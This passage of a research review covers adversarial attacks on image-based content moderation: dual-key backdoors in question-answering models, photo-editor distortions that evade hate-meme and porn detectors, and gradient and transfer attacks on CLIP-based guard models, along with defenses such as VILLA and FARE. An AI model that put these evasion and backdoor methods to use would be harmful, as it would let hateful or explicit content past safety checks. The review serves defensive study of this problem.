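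Having the extractor isn't always enough. *VLATTACK* (2023) uses public pretrained models to attack models derived from them. Its changes to images succeeded much less often when it used only the image encoder than when it used both of the model's encoders. Evtimov and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who guesses the wrong detector, or a platform that resizes images in a way the attacker doesn't expect. Both problems greatly weakened several of the attacks on detectors.

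Developers still reuse public components, although the components themselves have changed since. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, considers attacks with partial knowledge of a model particularly relevant because companies often combine open-source parts with their own. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports an attack through the image encoder that makes a model describe a tank as an ambulance.

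### Later attacks on region-feature models

The closest published follow-up, *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (Walmer, Sikka and colleagues, 2021), studies models that answer questions about photographs. It examines backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training. The attacker alters 1% of the training data and then passes the finished model on to a user. The model answers normally unless the image has a small patch at its center and the question starts with the word "consider", in which case it answers "wallet" whatever the question.

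The patch has to get through a frozen Faster R-CNN that passes on only 36 boxes and has never seen the patch before. If no box covers it, or the vector for that box looks like any other, the model can't learn to respond to it. Walmer and colleagues therefore designed patches that the detector would confidently recognize as a particular object with a particular attribute, such as purple flowers:

minimize over p: Σᵢ [ CE(objectᵢ, "flowers") + 0.1 · CE(attributeᵢ, "purple") ]

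Here *p* is the pattern on the patch, the sum runs over the detector's boxes, and CE is the log loss for the label in quotation marks. A recognizable object gets a high score, so its box is selected. Specifying the attribute as well gives finer control over the vector.

With the purple-flower patch, the backdoor worked 98.3% of the time, and the word "consider" triggered it without the patch only 1.1% of the time. Solid-color patches worked up to 80.1% of the time, but the word alone then triggered the backdoor on almost 30% of questions, so the model had partly learned to ignore the image. Patches cut from photographs of real objects generally did worse than solid-color ones. Across four detectors and ten question-answering models, optimized patches succeeded 91.8% of the time on average and solid-color ones 77.2%.

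Changing an image's pixels can therefore reliably place a distinctive signal in the region features, despite the box selection. Aiming for something the detector already recognizes also avoids a weakness of the two-stage attack, whose target vector may be impossible to produce. But the high success rates depend on a model that has learned to respond to the patch. The same patch on a hateful meme might do nothing to an untampered classifier. The patch is also easy to see because its size is a tenth of the image's shorter side, and Walmer and colleagues left fainter patterns to future work.

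Aggarwal and colleagues returned to hateful memes in 2023. They tested simple distortions that people with little knowledge of the classifier could make, rather than stronger attacks through the detector, and tried VILLA as a defense.

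## Whether region-feature training protects against image distortions

Aggarwal and colleagues tested three meme classifiers on distortions that anyone with a photo editor can make, such as blurring the caption or scattering black and white dots over the picture. They then trained one of the classifiers on perturbed region features to see whether this protected it against the distortions.

### Three datasets and nine distortions

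They used the Facebook set of 10,000 memes and two others, HarMeme and MAMI. HarMeme contains 3,544 social media memes about COVID-19 and US politics, of which they counted 26% as hateful. MAMI contains 10,000 memes, half of them misogynist. They tested on 1,000 memes each from the Facebook set and MAMI, but only 354 from HarMeme.

Two of the classifiers, UNITER and VisualBERT, take in region features from Faster R-CNN. The third instead joins one vector for the whole image, from the network ResNet, to one vector for the text, from the language model RoBERTa, and classifies the pair. For all three, Google's text-recognition service extracts the caption from the image, as a platform would have to do, so distorting the image can also change the words that reach the classifier.

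Three of the nine distortions target text. One blurs the caption, and another covers it with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The third, called "Add", puts the word "LOVE" somewhere in the image in a five-pixel font, because earlier research had found that adding this word to a text misleads hate-speech classifiers. Five more distort the whole picture: salt-and-pepper noise at low and high settings, a newsprint effect that redraws the picture in clusters of dots, and "spread" at low and high settings, which swaps pixels at random, giving a jittery look. The last combines the added word with salt-and-pepper noise over the whole picture.

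Aggarwal and colleagues chose settings that were supposed to keep the message intact, but they don't report checking this with readers.

### How much accuracy the distortions cost

The scores are macro-F1. For one label, such as "hateful", precision *P* (the share of flagged memes that are hateful) and recall *R* (the share of hateful memes flagged) combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

which is low if either number is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "hateful" and the F1 for "harmless", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. A classifier that called every meme in HarMeme harmless would be right about 74% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.85 for "harmless" and 0 for "hateful", which gives a macro-F1 of about 42 on a scale of 100.

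The table shows the scores on undistorted memes and the losses. Aggarwal and colleagues call the losses percentages, but the numbers in their tables are consistent only if the losses are differences in points.

| Dataset | Classifier | Clean macro-F1 | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | UNITER | 63.53 | 0.82 | 3.29 (newsprint) |
| Facebook | VisualBERT | 60.88 | 2.19 | 6.65 (high spread) |
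| Facebook | RoBERTa and ResNet | 63.10 | 1.57 | 3.92 (high salt and pepper) |
| HarMeme | UNITER | 78.51 | 9.94 | 27.66 (high spread) |
| HarMeme | VisualBERT | 75.57 | 8.57 | 28.20 (high spread) |
| HarMeme | RoBERTa and ResNet | 73.67 | 7.38 | 25.44 (high spread) |
| MAMI | UNITER | 84.99 | 2.97 | 6.81 (newsprint) |
| MAMI | VisualBERT | 85.00 | 3.61 | 8.57 (newsprint) |
| MAMI | RoBERTa and ResNet | 85.50 | 6.00 | 16.47 (word plus salt and pepper) |

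The abstract mentions a drop of up to 10%, which probably refers to UNITER's average loss on HarMeme. The largest single loss is almost three times that. High spread lowered VisualBERT's score on HarMeme to 47.4, not far above the 42 of a classifier that labels every meme harmless.

Scores on the Facebook set fell only slightly, partly because they were close to chance before the images were distorted. Guessing gives a score of about 50 on a balanced test set, so UNITER was only 13.5 points better than guessing, and the newsprint distortion removed about a quarter of that margin.

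Region features made no consistent difference. The classifier without boxes lost the most on MAMI and the least on HarMeme. Some of this classifier's results are hard to explain. On MAMI, it lost 0.11 points with the added word alone and 5 to 6 points with salt-and-pepper noise alone, but 16.47 points with both.

### From distorted pixels to a wrong answer

High spread can affect UNITER in several ways at once. It makes the edges of letters jagged, so the text-recognition service may misread words or miss them. It also changes the detector's scores, which can replace some of the 36 boxes with others. Even a box that stays in place gets a different vector, because the detector computes that vector from distorted pixels.

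VILLA-style training imitates only part of the effect of image distortion, because it keeps the boxes fixed and changes each vector only slightly. A misread word replaces one word vector with another, and a missed word removes the vector.

Much of the damage on HarMeme probably comes from worse text recognition. Blurring just the caption there lowered UNITER's score by 9.99 points, and high spread hurt the classifier without boxes nearly as much as the other two. On the Facebook set, however, UNITER scored 1.44 points higher when captions were blurred. *MemeTrace* (2026) reports a similar problem in a system that traces where memes come from. On a set of 20 memes, blur lowered human ratings of the system's answers from 4.85 to 4.25, mainly because the text became harder to read.

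Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that distorting the image does more harm than distorting the text. But their whole-image distortions also garble the caption, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distorting the image.

*Rainbow Noise* (Tong, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested image and caption changes separately, using memes about LGBTQ people and two newer classifiers without region features, MemeCLIP and MemeBLIP2. Common image corruptions such as noise and blur lowered each classifier's accuracy by about 2 points. Caption changes lowered it by up to 3.5 points for MemeCLIP and 4.9 for MemeBLIP2. The differences are small, and MemeBLIP2's accuracy on clean memes differs by 1.1 points between the image and caption tests. Still, the results suggest that the caption is at least as easy to exploit as the picture.

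### Three defenses

The first defense, contrastive learning, trains a model to give a meme and an altered copy of it similar vectors, and to give different memes different vectors. To make the copies, Aggarwal and colleagues blurred the picture, added random noise, shifted its colors, mirrored it or turned it gray. They also changed capital letters in the text, replaced characters with similar-looking ones or added typing errors. For a meme *i* and its altered copy *j*, the loss is

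ℓ(i, j) = −ln [ exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σ over k ≠ i of exp(sᵢₖ / τ) ]

where *s* is the cosine similarity of two vectors and *k* runs over everything else in the training batch, including the copy. The constant τ, here 0.5, sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose a meme's similarity is 0.8 to its own copy and 0.2 and 0 to two other memes. The loss is then 0.41. If the meme were no closer to its copy than to the first of the other memes, at 0.2, the loss would be 0.98. Training adds this loss to the ordinary one for classification.

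The second defense is VILLA, which Aggarwal and colleagues tried during pre-training and during fine-tuning. The best version used Gaussian noise in fine-tuning, whereas the original VILLA uses uniform noise, in which every value within a range is equally likely. They kept VILLA's default of three adversarial steps, so those steps presumably start from the noise and adjust it. Making up to five perturbed examples for each meme did no harm, but scores fell steadily beyond that.

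The third defense is an ensemble that averages the probabilities from the other two.

Contrastive learning was the least effective of the three defenses, even though the altered copies it trained on included blurred and noisy pictures. Aggarwal and colleagues describe all nine test distortions as unseen during training, which isn't quite true for this defense. The next table shows how much each defense changed UNITER's average score on distorted memes.

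| Defense | Facebook | HarMeme | MAMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive learning | −0.06 | −1.37 | −7.78 |
| VILLA with Gaussian noise | +2.27 | +0.48 | −3.22 |
| Ensemble | +2.52 | +0.85 | −2.28 |

The ensemble's small lead over VILLA may have nothing to do with distortions, because averaging two models often improves accuracy on any input. A fair comparison would need an ensemble of two undefended models, which Aggarwal and colleagues don't include.

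### Protection or general accuracy

A defended model can score higher on distorted memes because the distortions do less damage, or because the model classifies memes better in general. Scores on clean memes would show which, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report them for any defended model. The results for individual distortions give some indication. In the table below, "loss" is how much the distortion lowered the undefended UNITER's score, and "change" is how much higher or lower the VILLA-trained version scored on the same distorted memes. A negative loss means the distortion raised the score.

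| Distortion | Facebook loss | Facebook change | HarMeme loss | HarMeme change | MAMI loss | MAMI change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added word | 0.13 | +5.19 | −1.48 | −4.42 | 0.19 | −2.08 |
| Blurred caption | −1.44 | +3.14 | 9.99 | +2.91 | 1.29 | −1.47 |
| Salt and pepper on caption | −1.64 | +4.33 | 3.89 | +2.03 | 0.09 | −3.18 |
| Salt and pepper, low | 0.34 | +2.44 | 4.89 | −1.47 | 2.29 | −5.70 |
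| Salt and pepper, high | 2.04 | +1.90 | 16.62 | +1.81 | 4.42 | −3.73 |
| Newsprint | 3.29 | −0.26 | 7.86 | −1.06 | 6.81 | −4.81 |
| Spread, low | 0.52 | +3.67 | 13.39 | +1.83 | 1.19 | −2.05 |
| Spread, high | 2.70 | +1.76 | 27.66 | +5.03 | 5.14 | +0.25 |
| Added word plus salt and pepper | 1.40 | −1.80 | 6.61 | −2.41 | 5.30 | −6.21 |

On the Facebook set, the added word lowered the undefended model's score by 0.13 points, so a defense could recover at most 0.13. VILLA training raised the score on the distorted memes by 5.19 points, to about 5 points above the undefended model's score on clean ones. Aggarwal and colleagues also list how far each defended model remains below the undefended model's clean score, but they enter 0 whenever it is above, which makes this gain easy to overlook.

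On the Facebook set, VILLA training also helped less with the more damaging distortions, where protection should help most. It raised the score by an average of 3.75 points for the five distortions that lowered UNITER's score by about half a point or less, and by 0.40 points for the other four.

The defended model may even be more sensitive to strong distortions than the undefended one. The clean scores are missing, but scores on memes with the word "LOVE" added can roughly stand in for them. Aggarwal and colleagues got the same results when they added "CARESS" instead, so the text-recognition service probably seldom read the tiny word. The undefended model scores 3.2 points lower on newsprint memes than on memes with the added word, and the defended model scores 8.6 points lower. For high spread, the drops are 2.6 and 6.0 points.

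The HarMeme results look more like real protection. VILLA training lowered the score by 4.42 points on memes with the added word but raised it by 5.03 points under high spread, the most damaging distortion. This pattern is consistent with a defense that gives up some ordinary accuracy for robustness. But the protection is slight, since the defended model under high spread still scored about 22.6 points below the undefended model's clean score.

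The HarMeme figures are also uncertain, because changing the answers on a few of the 354 test memes can shift the score by a point or more. The loss and defense figures are consistent only if UNITER's clean score was 1.16 points higher in one set of calculations than in the other, a difference more than twice the average gain of 0.48.

On MAMI, VILLA training worsened the results for eight of the nine distortions, including those that barely affected the undefended model, so it probably also lowered accuracy on undistorted images. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that MAMI's images were already too poor for the training to help, citing an average bit depth of 4.30, compared with 9.54 for the Facebook set and 43.90 for HarMeme. It isn't clear what these averages measure, since an ordinary color image has 24 bits per pixel. The gains also don't rise with the averages, since the defense helped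 much more on the Facebook set than on HarMeme.

### A later test with clean scores

In *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025) again tested one of these distortions, high salt-and-pepper noise, on the Facebook memes. They compared ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2-VL-7B, a language model that also takes images, with a two-stage method. The first stage trains the model to classify memes, and the second trains it to give similar memes similar vectors. One version then classifies a new meme by looking up the most similar labeled memes in a collection. The table shows accuracy in percent.

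| Training | Clean memes | Noisy memes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.6 | 72.3 | 6.3 |
| Two-stage | 82.1 | 75.5 | 6.6 |
| Two-stage with lookup | 81.8 | 76.6 | 5.2 |
| The same, with noisy memes added to the collection | 81.8 | 78.4 | 3.4 |

Noise lowers the accuracy of two-stage training without lookup slightly more than that of ordinary fine-tuning. The two-stage model is still 3.2 points more accurate on noisy memes, but only because it is more accurate on clean ones, so this lead is not evidence of protection. The same could be true of VILLA training on the Facebook set.

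Adding noisy memes to the collection reduced the loss, but the method requires knowing the distortion in advance. Mei and colleagues recommend it for attacks that a platform has already detected.

### Worst-case perturbations

Aggarwal and colleagues tested nine fixed distortions but no images optimized against the classifier, and performance under fixed distortions is a poor guide to the worst case. In Evtimov and colleagues' experiments, feature matching flipped the classifier's label on several times as many memes as random noise did. It is unknown whether VILLA training would protect against feature matching.

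The closest later test used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern designed to fool models on almost any image. In *Rainbow Noise*, it did not reduce the accuracy of MemeCLIP, MemeBLIP2 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But a universal pattern is normally much weaker than a perturbation optimized for each meme.

Even without gradients, an uploader who can try all nine distortions on a meme can do better than the average results suggest, because only one has to work. The share of hateful memes that get past the classifier under at least one distortion would measure this risk better than the average loss does, but Aggarwal and colleagues don't report it.

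### What evaders do in practice

The best direct evidence about evasive images comes from pornographic advertising. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected about 4 million images from two Chinese social media sites, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo. Their system looks for images containing contact details, such as an account name or a QR code, then checks each person in them separately for explicit content. It found 4,353 explicit images that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed.

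All the tricks they identified were visible. Many images combined several, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Technique | Share of the evasive images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the image | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colors | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

Each of the four detectors caught only 28.5% to 39.7% of these images, and 35.6% got past all of them. These rates are worse than they would be for distorted images in general, because Yuan and colleagues kept only images that had fooled at least one detector. In a separate test on 250 ordinary pornographic images, mild noise hid the images almost as well as strong noise. Rotating an image by 45 degrees hid it better than rotating it by 90 or 180. The advertisers also disguised their contact details with slang, emojis and similar-sounding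 characters, apparently to get past text recognition.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with almost invisible perturbations and found none. To check that their system could have found them, they made 200 with the Carlini–Wagner attack, and it flagged 196. However, they searched only for clean-looking images that had evaded all four detectors. An image optimized against one detector might well fail to fool the other three, and the search would have missed it.

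Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. They found no incidents involving adversarial examples in a public database of AI incidents. They also obtained about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the training data, and the tricks they found in a small sample of the rest had been known for decades. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

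Their explanation is that an attacker will choose the easiest method that works. An attacker also has to beat more than one model. Facebook's spam defenses, for example, had several layers, and few posts reached the deep-learning layer at the bottom.

A lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody uses gradients, because an invisible, successful perturbation is unlikely to end up in an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged in a 2023 talk that they couldn't yet prove their claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for attacks on computer networks but relies on the same research.

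Simple distortions can still get pornographic images past commercial moderation services. In *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026), Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues tested services from Amazon, Google and OpenAI on 1,000 such images. Inverting the colors made Amazon's service accept 44.0% of the images it had previously flagged, compared with 6.3% for Google's and 8.1% for OpenAI's. With salt-and-pepper noise, limited by a measure of similarity to the original image, the figures were 45.5% for Amazon, 31.7% for Google and 30.4% for OpenAI.

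Alecci and colleagues also ran OpenAI's service on 11,605 memes from the Facebook set. It flagged 1,337 of them, but stopped flagging 21.5% of those when their colors were inverted. This is weak evidence about hate detection because the service presumably flagged most of the 1,337 for something other than hate. According to OpenAI's documentation, it checks images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but checks for hate only in text, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image without a separate caption.

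## Content classifiers built on whole-image encoders

Most newer content classifiers use an image encoder instead of an object detector. The encoder describes the whole picture with vectors for fixed positions, and many classifiers pass these vectors to a language model that decides whether the content breaks a rule. This design removes the box selection that interfered with gradients, and the encoder is often public, as the detector was.

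### From boxes to patches

The second step away from boxes, after grid features, was CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose output vectors have the same length, and it learned from 400 million captioned images. Its training uses the contrastive loss from the previous section, with an image's own caption in place of an altered copy (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025, *X-Transfer Attacks*). A second term compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Training therefore gives an image a vector similar to those of texts that describe it. To sort pictures into new categories, a user only has to encode phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and pick the phrase whose vector is most similar to each picture's.

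The transformer versions of CLIP divide an image into a fixed grid of square patches. With patches 14 pixels wide, a 224 × 224 pixel image has 256 patches. Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Replace-then-Perturb*, describe the output as one vector per patch plus a summary vector that CLIP compares with text. A patch vector is much like a grid feature, except that self-attention lets it use information from the whole image from the first layer.

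The rest of a meme classifier hardly has to change. *HateSieve*, by Su, Li and colleagues (2024), projects CLIP's patch vectors to the length of its text vectors and runs self-attention over both together, as VisualBERT did with box features and text. The system uses object outlines only to highlight the hateful part of a meme, not to classify it. It gets the outlines from a separate model, Segment Anything, and measures the attention inside each one with RoIAlign, a successor to region-of-interest pooling.

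### What classifiers use now

The simplest current design is a small classifier on top of CLIP's output, such as the NSFW ("not safe for work") detector from LAION, an organization that publishes image datasets. LAION trained the detector on 240,000 images and used it to remove 176 million images, about 3%, from its largest collection, according to Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*.

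The other common design is a guard model, usually a multimodal language model fine-tuned to check content. A connecting network passes the encoder's vectors to the language model, which processes them along with the text and writes a verdict. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's version, which has 11 billion parameters and covers 13 kinds of harm, including hate. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the content violates. It can check a user's prompt to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply.

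According to *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), recent research on image safety has moved toward fine-tuning such models. *SafeVision* (2025) presents one that also explains its decisions. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) still lists Llama Guard 3 Vision among the representative guards, along with LLaVA-Guard and OpenAI's moderation service.

None of these systems is known to use region features, and the 2025 meme classifiers in the previous section do not use them either. Platforms seldom publish the details of their classifiers, so an older VisualBERT or UNITER model may still be in use somewhere. Guard models mostly screen chatbot conversations, so they are only indirect evidence of what a social network runs on its posts.

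### Gradients reach the pixels again

In a classifier built on a patch encoder, every operation between the pixels and the output has a usable gradient. An attacker who has the weights can therefore run projected gradient descent directly on the pixels, without the two stages that Evtimov and colleagues needed.

Chi and colleagues tested this attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision with 100 harmful conversations that included an image. The table shows how many the model classified as safe.

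| Largest change to a pixel value | Harmful prompts passed | Harmful replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 | 82% | 27% |

Before the attack, the guard caught 79 of the 100 harmful prompts. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it caught 30, so the attack flipped at least 49 of the 79, or 62%. The two-stage attack on region-feature classifiers flipped 24%, with a budget about three times as large. The models and data differ too much for this comparison to measure the effect of removing the boxes, but the higher flip rate is what one would expect if the boxes had mainly been hampering the attack.

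An attacker with a budget of 255/255 can replace the whole picture, yet the guard still flagged 18% of the prompts. The text of those prompts may have been harmful enough without the image, or the optimization may have failed to find a better image. The guard also classifies a reply mostly by its words, which an altered image can't change. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both prompts and replies, and adding text-only checks to those that use the image. This would help less with memes like the one about the skunk, where the caption alone is harmless and there is no reply to check.

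A patch encoder's vectors also change continuously with the pixels, without the jumps that occur in a detector when one box replaces another. The feature changes possible within a small pixel budget therefore no longer split into separate groups, though they can still be large.

### The same encoder in many products

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) notes that most large vision-language models, which take both images and text, rely on CLIP as their image encoder. Many developers leave CLIP frozen and train only the parts that connect it to the language model. An attacker with a copy of the encoder may then be able to attack models they have never seen.

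In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested whether images made to attack one model also fool another that uses the same image encoder. They used OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, which combine the same CLIP encoder with different language models, and altered photographs by up to 4/255 to spoil one model's captions before giving them to the other. OpenFlamingo's captioning score fell from 79.7 on clean images to 8.3 on images made to attack LLaVA, and LLaVA's fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on images made to attack OpenFlamingo. Direct attacks were only somewhat more effective, lowering OpenFlamingo's score to 1.1 and LLaVA's to 3.1.

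Croce and colleagues attacked the LAION detector using its public CLIP encoder but not the classifier on top of it. Like Evtimov and colleagues, they used feature matching, but they matched the encoder's final output instead of a feature map and used 16 target images of the opposite class instead of one. With a budget of 8/255, the attack reduced the detector's accuracy on unsafe images from 99.6% to 28.2%. An attacker who also had the classifier could reduce it to 0%.

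Matching features is easier here than with hateful memes, because the LAION detector takes no text and any set of ordinary safe photographs can serve as the target. Croce and colleagues also perturbed safe images so that the detector would label them unsafe, which reduced its accuracy on safe images from 98.2% to 13.1%.

### One perturbation for many images and models

Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, trained a network to produce universal perturbations for vision-language models. They reversed the aim of contrastive training, so that each perturbation pushes images away from their own captions and toward unrelated ones. Their full attack also replaces one word of the text.

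Huang and colleagues made a stronger pattern by optimizing it against a large pool of public CLIP encoders. At each step, their method mainly selects the encoders that the current pattern fools least, which takes much less computation than using the whole pool. They limited the change to 12/255 and tested the pattern on nine CLIP encoders outside the pool and on four vision-language models whose encoders were also outside it.

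The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model lost. For example, a classifier that falls from 80% to 20% accuracy has lost 75%. The first column of results averages the losses of the nine encoders over eight image classification datasets, and the other columns are for captioning.

| Pattern | CLIP encoders | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 51.6 | 19.9 | 7.5 | 12.1 | 13.0 |
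| Pool of 1 encoder | 48.4 | 34.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 18.9 |
| Pool of 16 | 69.2 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 23.2 | 44.8 |
| Pool of 32 | 73.6 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 24.6 | 52.9 |
| Pool of 64 | 75.6 | 53.3 | 29.6 | 28.6 | 64.1 |

The pattern reduced the encoders' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 87.6%. A classifier that falls from 90% accuracy to guessing among ten labels loses 89% of its accuracy, so these encoders ended up close to chance. The pattern affected vision-language models less, and less evenly. MiniGPT-4 lost only 4.0% on one set of questions about images.

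The gain from a bigger pool suggests that CLIP encoders share weaknesses even when they differ in architecture and training data. A platform that uses an unusual CLIP encoder, or keeps the name of its encoder secret, would still be exposed. However, the universal pattern in *Rainbow Noise* had no effect on MemeCLIP. That pattern may have been weaker, or the caption may have determined most of MemeCLIP's decisions.

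Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, used a single public CLIP model to attack systems that aren't built on CLIP. Their universal pattern makes a classifier give a label of the attacker's choice, and the attacker needs only the names of the labels, not the classifier or its training data. Across 85 classifiers, the highest success rates were 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. The attack also reached 84% on commercial image search and 80% on commercial vision-language models. These are best cases, so the typical risk is lower, but they suggest that classifiers can share weaknesses with CLIP just by learning the same concepts.

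### Transfer to the models of 2026

In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on fourteen models, including several from this year. Here a "region" is a patch of pixels, not a detector's vector for a box. An open model maps which parts of the picture it attends to most while captioning. The attack changes the pixels in those parts first, then those in the next most important parts. The gradients come from three public CLIP models, and the attack doesn't need the target model's weights.

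Each of 1,000 images had its own target caption, and the perturbation budget was 16/255. An attack succeeded if another language model rated the similarity between the altered image's caption and the target above one half.

| Model | Success with random regions | Success with ordered regions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8% | 12% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 18% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 36% | 41% |
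| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 62% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 67% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 65% | 67% |

The column for random regions gives results for FOA-Attack, an earlier method with the same CLIP models and budget. Most of the success therefore comes from matching CLIP's features, and choosing the regions increases it somewhat. Size doesn't explain which models resist, since the small Gemma model was much harder to fool than the largest Qwen model. GPT-5.6 Luna was the hardest to fool, possibly because of a different encoder or deliberate protection, but OpenAI's model is closed, so outsiders can't easily tell.

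Kwak and colleagues also tried the universal perturbation of Huang and colleagues, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. This is compatible with the large losses above, because Kwak and colleagues counted only captions that matched a chosen target, while Huang and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy. The comparison is also flawed because the universal pattern can't have been under the same limit as the other attacks. It changed pixel values by an average of 0.20 of the full range, and a limit of 16/255 allows at most 0.063.

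Captions and moderation decisions both depend on the encoder's description of the image, though a wrong caption does not necessarily mean a wrong moderation decision. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that small perturbations can still change the moderation decisions of current commercial image models.

### False alarms in guard models

An attacker can also try to make a guard block harmless images. Chi and colleagues thought an attacker would gain little from this. Shi and colleagues disagree, because someone could spread altered photographs online, and a service would then refuse requests from people who used them innocently. Enough false alarms might lead a company to switch its guard off.

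The attacker in this case doesn't know what text will accompany the image. When Shi and colleagues optimized images only to produce the verdict "unsafe", using a few sample prompts, the attack on Llama Guard 3 Vision succeeded 96.5% of the time with those prompts but 68.7% with new ones. Optimizing images to match the features of one unsafe image instead succeeded 59.2% of the time with new prompts.

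One attack compares the altered image with many unsafe images and gives the most weight to those whose features are already nearest. Its objective also includes the classifier's verdict. The attack succeeded about 85% of the time with 100 reference images and 38% with only one. A single target makes the attack copy details unrelated to being unsafe, such as a particular texture or color.

On one of the two sets of everyday photographs, this method made four guards raise false alarms on 75.6% to 85.9% of images with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and on 70.4% to 80.6% with a limit of 8/255. JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision at 8/255 from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. The pattern is therefore more robust than the stop-sign perturbations that Lu and colleagues undid by halving the resolution.

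Images made to cause false alarms in one guard triggered another in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the guards' different image encoders, so these four products don't share a weak point as OpenFlamingo and LLaVA did. But the attack wasn't designed to transfer. It used one guard at a time, and Shi and colleagues consider low transfer useful to an attacker who wants to disrupt only a competitor. An attack optimized against many encoders, like that of Huang and colleagues, might transfer better. Transfer also matters less when the guard's own weights are public, as they are for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

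### Training the encoder to resist

A shared encoder also offers a single place to put a defense. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder φ to minimize

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays fixed. They called the method FARE. As in *E²AT*, the attack pushes the output as far as possible from that of the clean image, and training pulls it back. VILLA teaches the model above the features to tolerate changes in them, while FARE makes the changes themselves smaller.

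Because the clean image is the reference, the new encoder also learns to give nearly the same vectors as the old one on ordinary images, so developers can swap it into a finished model without retraining the rest. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the similarity between an image and a text changes by at most 2/‖φ₀(x)‖ times the distance between the old and new image vectors. If the old vector has length 10 and the new one differs from it by 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

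An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to give attacked ImageNet photographs their correct labels. This ties the encoder to ImageNet's categories and damages its vectors for other content more. The table shows LLaVA's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tasks with each encoder. The first column gives the perturbation budget used in training.

| Encoder | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
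|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. In one test, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with the stronger FARE encoder. Preventing any loss of accuracy is much harder, and LLaVA's average score still fell from 65.0 to 26.3.

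FARE also stopped attacks that transfer from ordinary CLIP. With the milder FARE encoder, LLaVA's captioning score on images made to attack OpenFlamingo was 115.9, about as high as on clean images. But an attack on the FARE encoder itself lowered the score to 31.0. Part of the protection therefore depends on the attacker targeting a different encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues have published theirs, and attackers would switch to it if many products adopted it.

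The stronger FARE encoder also lowered scores on tests that are not in the table. LLaVA's score for recognizing whether an object was in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3. CLIP's average accuracy on 13 image classification datasets fell from 73.1% to 61.1%, and on satellite photographs it fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust CLIP models on natural variation in images and found that they did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

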